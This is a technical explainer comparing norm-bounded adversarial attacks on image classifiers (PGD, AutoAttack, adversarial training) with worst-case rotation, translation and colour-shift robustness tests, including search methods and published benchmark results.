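# Worst-case rotations and colour shifts as robustness tests for vision models, compared with norm-bounded adversarial attacks

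## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and pixel distance

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture a category, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. It is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when a picture changes but its subject remains recognisable. Researchers usually test the worst case by searching a range of permitted changes to each picture for one that produces a wrong answer. In the best-known test, every pixel may change independently, but only by a tiny amount. Another kind of test permits only a few everyday operations, such as a small rotation or a shift in colour, which can change individual pixels a great deal.

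### Pixels, scores and losses

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. In an ordinary image file, each number is an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1, which is why the literature often uses fractions like 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness). A 32 by 32 pixel image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

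Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network turns the list of pixel values into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

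A loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the parameters so that the average loss over many labelled images falls. To find which way to adjust them, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The same calculation works for the pixels if the parameters are held fixed. The gradient then gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss.

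Researchers in this area often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as cat and truck. ImageNet is much larger and contains photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers usually resize and crop these photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier labels correctly.

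### Measuring the size of a change

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an image that looks similar to the original but gets a different label from the classifier. A program can easily compare the labels, but checking visual similarity would take a formal account of human perception, which nobody has. Researchers therefore settled on a substitute, the numerical distance between the two images' pixel values.

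Two ways of measuring that distance dominate. Write δ for the list of changes, one entry per pixel value. Then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an image is the largest absolute change in any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. If a grey image of three pixels changes from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76), the pixel changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. The ℓ∞ norm is 0.04, and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

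The budget ε is the largest norm that the test allows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the three-pixel change is too big because one pixel alone exceeds the limit. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't depend on how many pixels change, so all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may move by the full 8/255 at once, giving an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to move a single value through half its range, or every value by a little over 2/255.

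### Projected gradient descent

A norm-bounded attack is a search for the change, within the budget, that raises the loss most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's parameters and *L* the loss. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, performs gradient ascent on the loss. It runs as follows.

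1. Choose a random change δ inside the budget and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by a fixed step α where its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α where the entry is negative.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. Do the same for any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. This cutting back is the projection.
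5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value's perturbation that starts at +3 (in units of 1/255) and has a positive gradient moves to +5, then +7. The next step takes it to +9, which the projection cuts to +8, and it stays there unless its gradient changes sign.

The search uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size, because an ℓ∞ budget sets the same limit on every pixel value's change. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where the g's are the gradient entries and the δ's are the changes. This sum is largest when each δ is at its limit and has the same sign as its g. Thousands of tiny positive terms then add up, which is why changes too faint to notice can do so much damage. Under an ℓ2 budget, the search steps along the gradient itself and scales the whole change down if it exceeds the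 budget.

A search of this kind can get stuck on a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher peak exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found many separate peaks of very similar height and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture applies to attacks that change pixels freely within an ℓ∞ budget, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss is far more irregular for rotations.

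### AutoAttack

Researchers report attack results in two ways. Worst-case accuracy, which most papers call robust accuracy, is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under every change the search tried. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses the attack success rate, defined as the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. If a model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% worst-case accuracy, the attack success rate is about 21%.

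Both figures depend on the quality of the search. When PGD finds no error, it may have missed one, so a weak attack makes a vulnerable model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many such misses to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct category a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

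Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, climbing the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a different loss, based on the gaps between the top scores, which does not change when all the scores grow by the same factor;
- FAB, a gradient-based method that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
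- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply tries up to 5,000 changed versions of the image.

AutoAttack needs no tuning by the user, which matters because researchers have little incentive to tune an attack well against a defence they have just built. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

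### Adversarial training

The most successful defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues define adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training with the average loss (the 𝔼) taken over attacked images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images. If the inner maximum were computed exactly and were small for every image, no change within the budget could fool the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a network trained this way has no such guarantee, and researchers have to attack it again to measure how well it resists attacks.

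A norm-robust model is one trained against norm-bounded attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a step of this training, with the usual ten rounds of PGD, takes nine times as much computation as a normal training step.

### Where the norm-bounded test stands

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain the standard ranking of norm-robust models in *RobustBench*. Their default test is AutoAttack, and they admit only models on which its result is likely to be meaningful. These models must have generally nonzero gradients, give deterministic outputs and not run an optimisation for each image. The ImageNet scores come from the same 5,000 validation images that *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses.

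In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. A model from Bartoldson and colleagues now leads the RobustBench table, with 73.71% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a transformer (a network design first used for text) and many artificially generated training images. The table below compares these results with those of models without adversarial training.

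| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024), top of RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023), top of RobustBench | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 97.00% | 86.06% |
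| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (2023), top of RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives higher figures for the MeanSparse family of models than RobustBench does, with 75.28% against 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% against 58.92% on ImageNet. This is probably because RobustBench accepts outside attacks designed for a particular model and uses the best known estimate in place of the AutoAttack figure. A gap of two or three points is larger than the differences between the leading CIFAR-10 entries, so their exact order deserves little weight.

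Progress on the ranking has slowed, and Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. Researchers still choose norm-robust models from it. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 ImageNet classifiers from the list, ranked by AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The drop is larger than the table suggests because the table's ordinary models are old and fairly small. Bunzel compared all 30 norm-robust ImageNet models in RobustBench with ordinary models of the same design and found the robust models 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

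An accuracy of 100% is also not a realistic target at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that worst-case accuracy levels off near 90% however much computing power goes into training. They then showed people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy was 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or produced something that looked like another one. The exact share is uncertain, since the only participants were three members of the research team, with the language model GPT-4 as a fourth judge. But a change of 8/255 can evidently alter what people see in a 32-by-32-pixel image.

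### Similar images that are far apart

For most images, a small norm is good evidence that two versions look alike, but as Engstrom and colleagues point out, a large norm is not good evidence that they look different. If a row of alternating black and white pixels, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, shifts by one place to become 1, 0, 1, 0, every value changes by 1, the largest change possible, yet a viewer would see the same stripes. Brightening a whole picture by a tenth of the full range changes every value by more than 25/255, over three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A slight rotation also causes large changes in pixel values along the sharp edges in a photograph, and a change of hue can alter every pixel of a coloured object without moving its outline.

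A tilted or recoloured photograph usually lies far outside the norm budget, so no norm-bounded search can reach it. When Mądry and colleagues set out the ℓ∞ version in 2017, they named broader notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research. Some later work drops the limit on pixel change. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on images that had been visibly changed, for example by overlaying geometric patterns, but whose subjects were still recognisable.

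## Two definitions of a nearby image: bounded pixel change and bounded transformation

Every worst-case test needs a rule for which altered images count as close to the original, since the model passes on a picture only if it labels all of them correctly. Norm-bounded tests use a norm ball, the set of all images within the budget ε of the original *x*. Rotation and colour tests use a transformation set, which consists of the images that a named operation *T* can make from *x* while the operation's parameters φ stay inside a stated range Φ:

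$$\text{norm ball}=\{x+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}\qquad\text{transformation set}=\{T(x;\varphi):\ \varphi\in\Phi\}$$

### The size and reach of each set

A norm ball has one dimension for each pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. With a budget of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, from 8 below its original level to 8 above, so the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷² different image files. A transformation set usually has between one and five dimensions. The rotation angle is one, shifting the image horizontally and vertically adds two, and changes in hue and saturation add two more. Rotations from −30° to 30° in one-degree steps produce only 61 images.

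Each possible CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the rotated copies of one image lie on a curve through the original. A norm ball contains only the images within a small fixed distance of the original, and it contains all of them. The curve includes almost none of those images, but it extends beyond the ball to images in which some pixels have changed from black to white. *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) describes the space of pixel noise as "dense and narrow" and the space of colour transformations as sparser but broader.

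The curve also leaves the ball after a very small transformation. A hue shift of 1.9° is enough to change a pure red pixel by 8/255, and an even smaller rotation can have a similar effect. In an image 32 pixels wide, a rotation of about a tenth of a degree moves a sharp black-and-white edge near the border by 3% of a pixel, which can change the pixels along it by about 3% of the full range, or roughly 8/255. A test that allows rotations of up to 30° therefore shares very few of its images with the norm-bounded test. A model could be robust to every change in one set and still fail on the other, so only experiments can show how far robustness transfers between them.

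### Rotation and translation

Engstrom and colleagues measure positions from the centre of the image. They turn the picture by an angle θ and then slide it by δu pixels along one axis and δv pixels along the other, so that the pixel at (*u*, *v*) moves to the point (*u*′, *v*′), where

$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u\qquad\text{and}\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

Rotating an image by an angle θ without translation moves a pixel at distance *r* from the centre by 2*r* sin(θ/2). For example, a 10° rotation moves a pixel at (100, 0), which is close to the border of a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, to (100 cos 10°, 100 sin 10°), or about (98.5, 17.4). That is a distance of about 17 pixels. A pixel only ten pixels from the centre moves less than two.

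The new positions are rarely whole numbers, so programs usually work backwards. For each pixel in the new image, they calculate the corresponding point in the original, then estimate the colour there from nearby pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. In the example, the pixel at (100, 0) in the rotated image corresponds to the point (98.5, −17.4) in the original. The closest of the four neighbours contributes about 33% of the new colour and the farthest about 18%.

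This averaging blurs the picture slightly. If a row of alternating black and white pixels shifts by half a pixel, bilinear interpolation turns the whole row into uniform grey. A model may therefore fail on a rotated image partly because the image has lost detail. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps the original colours but leaves jagged edges. It also makes a gradient search for the angle impossible, because a tiny turn either changes nothing or swaps one pixel for another. Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which let them compute how the loss changes with the angle.

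Image libraries differ in how they rotate images by default. PyTorch's *rotate* function copies the nearest pixel, while the rotation function in Kornia, an image-processing library, averages the four nearest. Two researchers who both test "rotations of up to 10°" can therefore give their models different images.

They also have to decide what to do with the corners. Rotating a square image inside a frame of the same size cuts off its corners and leaves four empty triangles, which cover 7% of the frame at 10° and 15% at 30°. The usual choice is to fill them with black. The documentation for Albumentations, a library for altering training images, describes cropping as an alternative to these black triangles. Other programs can repeat the pixels at the border, mirror the image across it, or enlarge the frame to fit the whole rotated image.

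Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty areas with black in their main experiments. They repeated some of the tests on images with a wide black margin, so that a rotation or translation could not push any of the original picture out of the frame, and others with mirrored borders. The filling can affect a model's accuracy as well as the look of the picture, so anyone reporting a test has to state both the filling and the interpolation.

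### Hue and saturation

A colour shift leaves every pixel in its place and changes its red, green and blue values. Most tests convert those values to hue, saturation and value (HSV), make the change, and convert back. Write *M* for the largest of the three values and *m* for the smallest. Then

$$V=M\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=\frac{M-m}{M}$$

with *S* set to 0 for black. Saturation is 0 for any grey and 1 for any colour that lacks at least one of the three components entirely. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°. Between two neighbours on this list, one component stays at *M*, another stays at *m*, and the third moves evenly from one to the other.

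Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shift the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts and leave the value alone. Their reasoning is that people name objects by shape more than by colour, so a recoloured truck is still a truck. With hue in degrees, their formulas are

$$H'=(H+\delta_H)\bmod 360^\circ\qquad S'=\mathrm{clip}(S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1)\qquad V'=V$$

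The "mod" wraps the hue round the wheel, and "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Pure red is (1, 0, 0), with hue 0° and saturation and value both 1. Shifting the hue by 30°, halfway to yellow, raises the green component from 0 to 0.5 and gives the orange (1, 0.5, 0). That change in green is about 16 times a budget of 8/255.

Hue is an angle, so a shift past 360° should wrap around to 0°. A pinkish red at 350°, shifted by 30°, should move to 20°. The formula printed in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) clips the hue at 360° instead. Taken literally, it would stop this colour at pure red, and a shift of half a turn would turn every hue from cyan through blue to magenta the same red. The functions in Kornia's *Adjustment* documentation wrap the hue.

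Researchers also disagree on how to shift saturation. Hosseini and Poovendran add an amount to it, while Hsiung and colleagues multiply it by a factor *k*:

$$S'=\mathrm{clip}(k\,S,\,0,\,1)$$

The dull red (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) has a value of 0.8 and a saturation of (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5. Multiplying the saturation by 1.3 raises it to 0.65, so the two smaller components fall to 0.8 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.28 and the pixel becomes (0.8, 0.28, 0.28). Those two components each change by 0.12, nearly 4 times a budget of 8/255. Adding 0.3 to the saturation instead raises it to 0.8 and gives the much stronger red (0.8, 0.16, 0.16).

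Another definition, available in Kornia, moves each pixel away from its own shade of grey. With the common weights for grey (30% red, 59% green and 11% blue), a factor of 1.3 turns the same dull red into (0.88, 0.36, 0.36). This changes the largest component too, so it doesn't preserve HSV value.

The difference between adding and multiplying is greatest for grey. A grey pixel such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a saturation of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any factor. A hue shift has no effect either, because grey is at the centre of the colour wheel. The norm ball around a black-and-white photograph is as large as the one around a colour photograph, but the transformation set contains only the original image, so the model passes if it classifies that image correctly.

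Adding a constant to the saturation, unlike multiplying it, can give grey pixels a visible colour. A grey pixel has no true hue, but a program must store some number for it, and Kornia's HSV conversion uses zero, the hue of red. Adding 0.3 to the saturation therefore turns mid-grey into the dull pink (0.5, 0.35, 0.35). Two neighbouring pixels at (0.51, 0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51, 0.50) look the same to most people, but the same addition makes one distinctly pink and the other distinctly green. A grey road or an overcast sky can then show coloured speckles that were not visible in the photograph. Multiplying the saturation by 1.3 leaves both pixels looking grey, so it is the safer choice for testing natural colour changes.

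Hue and saturation shifts usually preserve more of a picture than their pixel distance suggests. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) explain this in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* by distinguishing additive from functional changes. An additive change adds a separate δ to each pixel, while a functional change applies one function *f* to every pixel, so (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) becomes (*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)). Pixels that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour, and boundaries and shading can survive a change large enough to ruin the picture if each pixel changed independently.

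### Value is not perceived brightness

Hosseini and Poovendran describe value as brightness and treat it as the part of the image that holds the object's structure. If that were right, a hue shift would alter colour and nothing else. But value is only the largest of three components, and the eye is far more sensitive to green light than to blue. The formula in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, from the body that sets web standards, weights the components accordingly:

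$$L=0.2126\,R+0.7152\,G+0.0722\,B$$

Here *R*, *G* and *B* are amounts of light, which a program gets by undoing the non-linear coding of image files. This step leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Pure yellow (1, 1, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 1) both have value 1, but their relative luminances are about 0.93 and 0.07. A 180° hue shift from yellow to blue therefore cuts the luminance to about a thirteenth without changing the value. A wasp's black stripes stand out sharply against yellow but would be much harder to see against pure blue, so the shift weakens part of the pattern that identifies the animal.

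Lowering the saturation to zero can do more damage, because it sets all three components of a pixel to their old maximum. Pure blue and pure yellow both become white, so a blue figure on a yellow background would disappear, even though the HSV value of every pixel is unchanged.

A hue shift of a given size also doesn't always make the same visible difference. A shift of 30° raises the relative luminance of pure red from 0.21 to 0.37, but that of pure green only from 0.72 to 0.73. Laidlaw and Feizi tried HSV for their attack and judged it perceptually inaccurate and difficult to differentiate. They preferred CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour and in which the distance between two points roughly matches the difference people see. In one of their example images, the attack produced bright green blotches when run in RGB but not in CIELUV.

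An HSV shift is easy to understand and reproduce from its two parameters. However, a hue shift can also change contrast, so a model may fail because of the contrast change rather than the new colour. To separate the two effects, researchers can use CIELUV, or the YUV format from video coding, which stores the greyscale picture in one channel and the colour in the other two.

### Range and order

The range has as much influence on a score as the type of transformation. If one range contains another, a complete search of the wider range can never give a higher worst-case accuracy, because every image that fooled the model in the narrower range is still available. Published tests differ widely:

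| Test | Rotation | Sliding | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | up to 30° either way | about 10% of the image size in each direction | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | none | none | whole wheel | up to 1 added or subtracted |
| Hsiung and colleagues | up to 10° either way | none | whole wheel | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |

Hsiung and colleagues also vary brightness and contrast, and in some tests they add pixel noise with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. Their limits on rotation and saturation are mild, but their hue range is the widest possible. Searching all hues can turn a tomato cyan, so a low score on the hue test is little evidence of how a model handles the small colour casts that a camera or lamp produces. Testing for those casts would require a hue range of a few degrees.

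Kornia measures hue shifts in radians, while PyTorch's `torchvision.transforms.functional.adjust_hue` measures them as a fraction of a full turn. So the same setting of 0.5 means a shift of about 29° in Kornia and 180° in PyTorch.

When a test combines several operations, the result can depend on their order. Suppose a rotation with bilinear interpolation blends a red pixel (1, 0, 0) and a green pixel (0, 1, 0) equally, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0). A 30° hue shift then turns this into (0.25, 0.5, 0). If the hue shift comes first, the two pixels become (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5), which blend to (0.5, 0.75, 0.25). The two results differ by 0.25 in every component, about eight times a budget of 8/255. This difference arises only where differently coloured areas meet. Hsiung and colleagues let their attack search over the order as well as the parameters, because some orders fool a model more often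 than others.

The order of the steps in a composite attack also affects what the pixel budget limits. If the noise is added last, the final image stays within ε of the transformed one, but a saturation boost of 1.3 applied after the noise can increase a change of 8/255 to more than 10/255. Many classifiers expect pixel values rescaled to average near zero, and PyTorch's hue function does not work on negative numbers, so the colour shift has to come before the rescaling.

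Combining the two kinds of change, in either order, creates images that neither can reach alone. Laidlaw and Feizi proved this for greyscale images, with a functional change that brightens or darkens the whole picture. Suppose two pixels both start at 0.5. Brightening by 10% brings them to 0.55, and noise of 0.03 in opposite directions then makes them 0.58 and 0.52. Noise of that size alone could not move a pixel from 0.5 to 0.58, and brightening alone would leave the two pixels equal. A model that passes both tests separately may therefore still fail against a composite attack.

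### Freer changes to position and colour

Rotations and uniform colour shifts are the most tightly limited of what researchers call unrestricted attacks, which pixel distance does not bound. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives every pixel its own small displacement and penalises displacements that distort the picture locally. This takes two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image, while a rotation takes one. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, displace only the colour channels and leave the greyscale picture unchanged. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, learns a recolouring function by setting new colours at a grid of points in colour space and interpolating between them. It limits how far each colour may move and penalises treating similar colours differently. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable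 Filters* (2020) describes a simpler method that passes each pixel through a piecewise-linear curve. Other attacks recolour by region. *ColorFool* (2019) uses a program to divide a photograph into regions, then picks natural-looking colours for sensitive ones such as sky and skin and recolours the rest at random. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) replaces the hand-picked regions and uncontrolled colours with a library of colour distributions, and refines the result using the gradient of a substitute model. Chen and colleagues divide an image into segments and give each its own linear colour change, with up to 12 parameters, so their attack ranges from uniform recolouring, with one segment, to ordinary pixel noise, with one segment per pixel.

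## Searching for the worst rotation and shift

Norm-bounded attacks rely on gradients because no computer could try every image in a norm ball. A transformation set has so few dimensions that cruder searches are practical. Engstrom and colleagues compared trying evenly spaced settings, trying a few settings at random, and following the gradient of the loss. On colour photographs, the gradient search was easily the weakest, although it is the standard tool for pixel noise.

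### Grid search

Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. Engstrom and colleagues used five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image. On CIFAR-10 the shifts were −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles ran from −30° to 30° in steps of 2°. A model passes on an image only if it labels all 775 versions correctly. Testing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes at most 7.75 million runs of the model, and usually far fewer, since the search can stop at the model's first error on each image.

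A grid search needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a system that outsiders can query over the internet but not inspect.

The grid's weakness is that the number of versions multiplies with every new parameter. Adding hue and saturation at ten values each would raise 775 versions to 77,500. The grid also misses any failure that lies between its points, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the grid figure. On ImageNet, where Engstrom and colleagues used images 299 pixels wide and shifts of up to 24 pixels, neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart. Neighbouring angles are 2° apart, which moves a pixel at the border by about five pixels. Trying every whole-pixel shift with every whole degree would take 49 × 49 × 61 = 146,461 versions, and only a mathematical proof can cover the whole range.

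### Worst-of-k

Worst-of-*k* draws *k* random settings from the allowed range and keeps the one with the highest loss. How well it works depends on how common failures are. Suppose that a share *p* of the transformations fools the model on a particular image. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

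$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If 5% of the transformations fool the model, ten random draws find one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is 89% if the share is 20%, but only 10% if the share is 1%. To be 95% sure of finding a failure, a tester needs 59 draws when the share is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. These figures don't depend on the number of parameters, so adding hue and saturation makes failures harder for worst-of-*k* to find only if it makes them rarer.

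The formula assumes that the tester checks all *k* answers. Checking only the image with the highest loss can miss an error. For a picture of a cat, one draw might give cat 0.45 and dog 0.55, which is a wrong answer with a loss of 0.80. Another might give cat 0.40, dog 0.35 and ship 0.25, which is a correct answer with a higher loss, 0.92. Finding the highest loss also requires the model's probability for the correct category, whereas its answers are enough to check for errors. Either way, the draws don't depend on earlier results, so a computer can process them all at once.

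The expected worst-of-*k* accuracy on a test set is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over its images, and *p* may vary widely between them. If every image had *p* = 20%, random accuracy would be 80% and worst-of-10 accuracy about 11%. If half the images had *p* = 0 and half had *p* = 40%, random accuracy would still be 80%, but worst-of-10 accuracy about 50%. A random test alone therefore can't show how a model will do in the worst case.

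### Gradient search over parameters

A gradient search starts at a random angle and shift and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the loss. It resembles PGD, except that it changes three parameters instead of thousands of pixel values. To find which way to turn the image, the program combines two sets of numbers:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\sum_i g_i\,\frac{dx'_i}{d\theta}$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value *i*, and *dx*′ᵢ/*dθ* is the rate at which that value changes as the image turns. Computing *g*ᵢ requires full access to the network, including its parameters, and computing *dx*′ᵢ/*dθ* requires a smooth form of interpolation, such as bilinear. Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 steps per image, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range, which was enough to cross the whole range.

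### Results for standard models

Engstrom and colleagues posted their study in 2017 and published it in 2019 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The models are old: a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of the normally trained versions.

| Dataset | Clean | Random | Worst-of-10 | Gradient search | Grid search |
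|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |

One random transformation lowers the ImageNet model's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the grid search lowers it by about 45. On CIFAR-10, the grid search reduces accuracy to below 3%. In the same study, models robust to norm-bounded attacks also misclassified most images under the grid search.

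Failures cluster on certain images. If all ImageNet images were equally vulnerable, a random accuracy of 63.39% would imply a worst-of-10 accuracy of about 1% (0.6339¹⁰), but the measured figure is 47.83%. Engstrom and colleagues also counted failures directly and found that the model failed at only a few grid points on most images, but at a fifth of the points or more on a substantial minority. Ten random draws usually find a failure on images in that minority, but often miss the few failures on other images. On ImageNet, the grid fooled the model on at least 16% of images that worst-of-10 had missed.

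Rotations lowered accuracy more than translations did. With rotations alone, grid accuracy was 24.71% on CIFAR-10 and 44.98% on ImageNet, compared with 66.17% and 60.42% with translations alone. Standard training on both datasets already uses random crops, which expose the network to shifted objects but not to tilted ones.

Combining rotation and translation can also cause errors that neither causes alone. On MNIST, the model misclassified 29% of images under rotations alone and 10% under translations alone, so at most 39% failed under one or the other. It misclassified 74% when the grid combined both, which means more than a third of the digits failed only when rotated and translated together.

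### Why gradients fail on angles

On CIFAR-10, a 200-step gradient search reduced the model's accuracy less than a single random transformation did. The search took 40 times as much computation as worst-of-10, assuming a backward pass through the network takes about as much as a forward pass. On ImageNet, relying on gradient search, as is usual for pixel attacks, would have put the model's worst-case accuracy at 63%, twice the figure from grid search.

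Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and horizontal shift for several images and found a surface with many low peaks. A gradient search can get stuck on a low peak while a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST the surface had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction.

Mądry and colleagues had found that the peaks for pixel changes are of similar height, so it matters little which one the search reaches. A pixel attack can also choose the sign of every change separately, while a rotation's single angle determines all the changes, so many positive and negative terms in the sum above cancel. A search over 3,072 pixel values can usually find a direction in which the loss still rises, whereas a search over angles has only two directions to try.

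The gradient also becomes unreliable after a small rotation. With bilinear interpolation, it depends only on the four original pixels around each sampled point. A rotation of 0.6°, which is 1% of the range from −30° to 30°, moves the border of a 299-pixel image by about 1.6 pixels. The colours there then come from different pixels, and the old gradient is of little use for predicting how they change.

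Part of the unevenness probably comes from the networks' design. According to *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025), much of the sensitivity of convolutional networks is caused by aliasing, a distortion that arises when a layer keeps too few samples to represent fine detail. For example, if a layer keeps every second value, moving the image by one pixel changes which values it keeps. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that one fixed change, too small to see, fooled the networks of its day 30% of the time.

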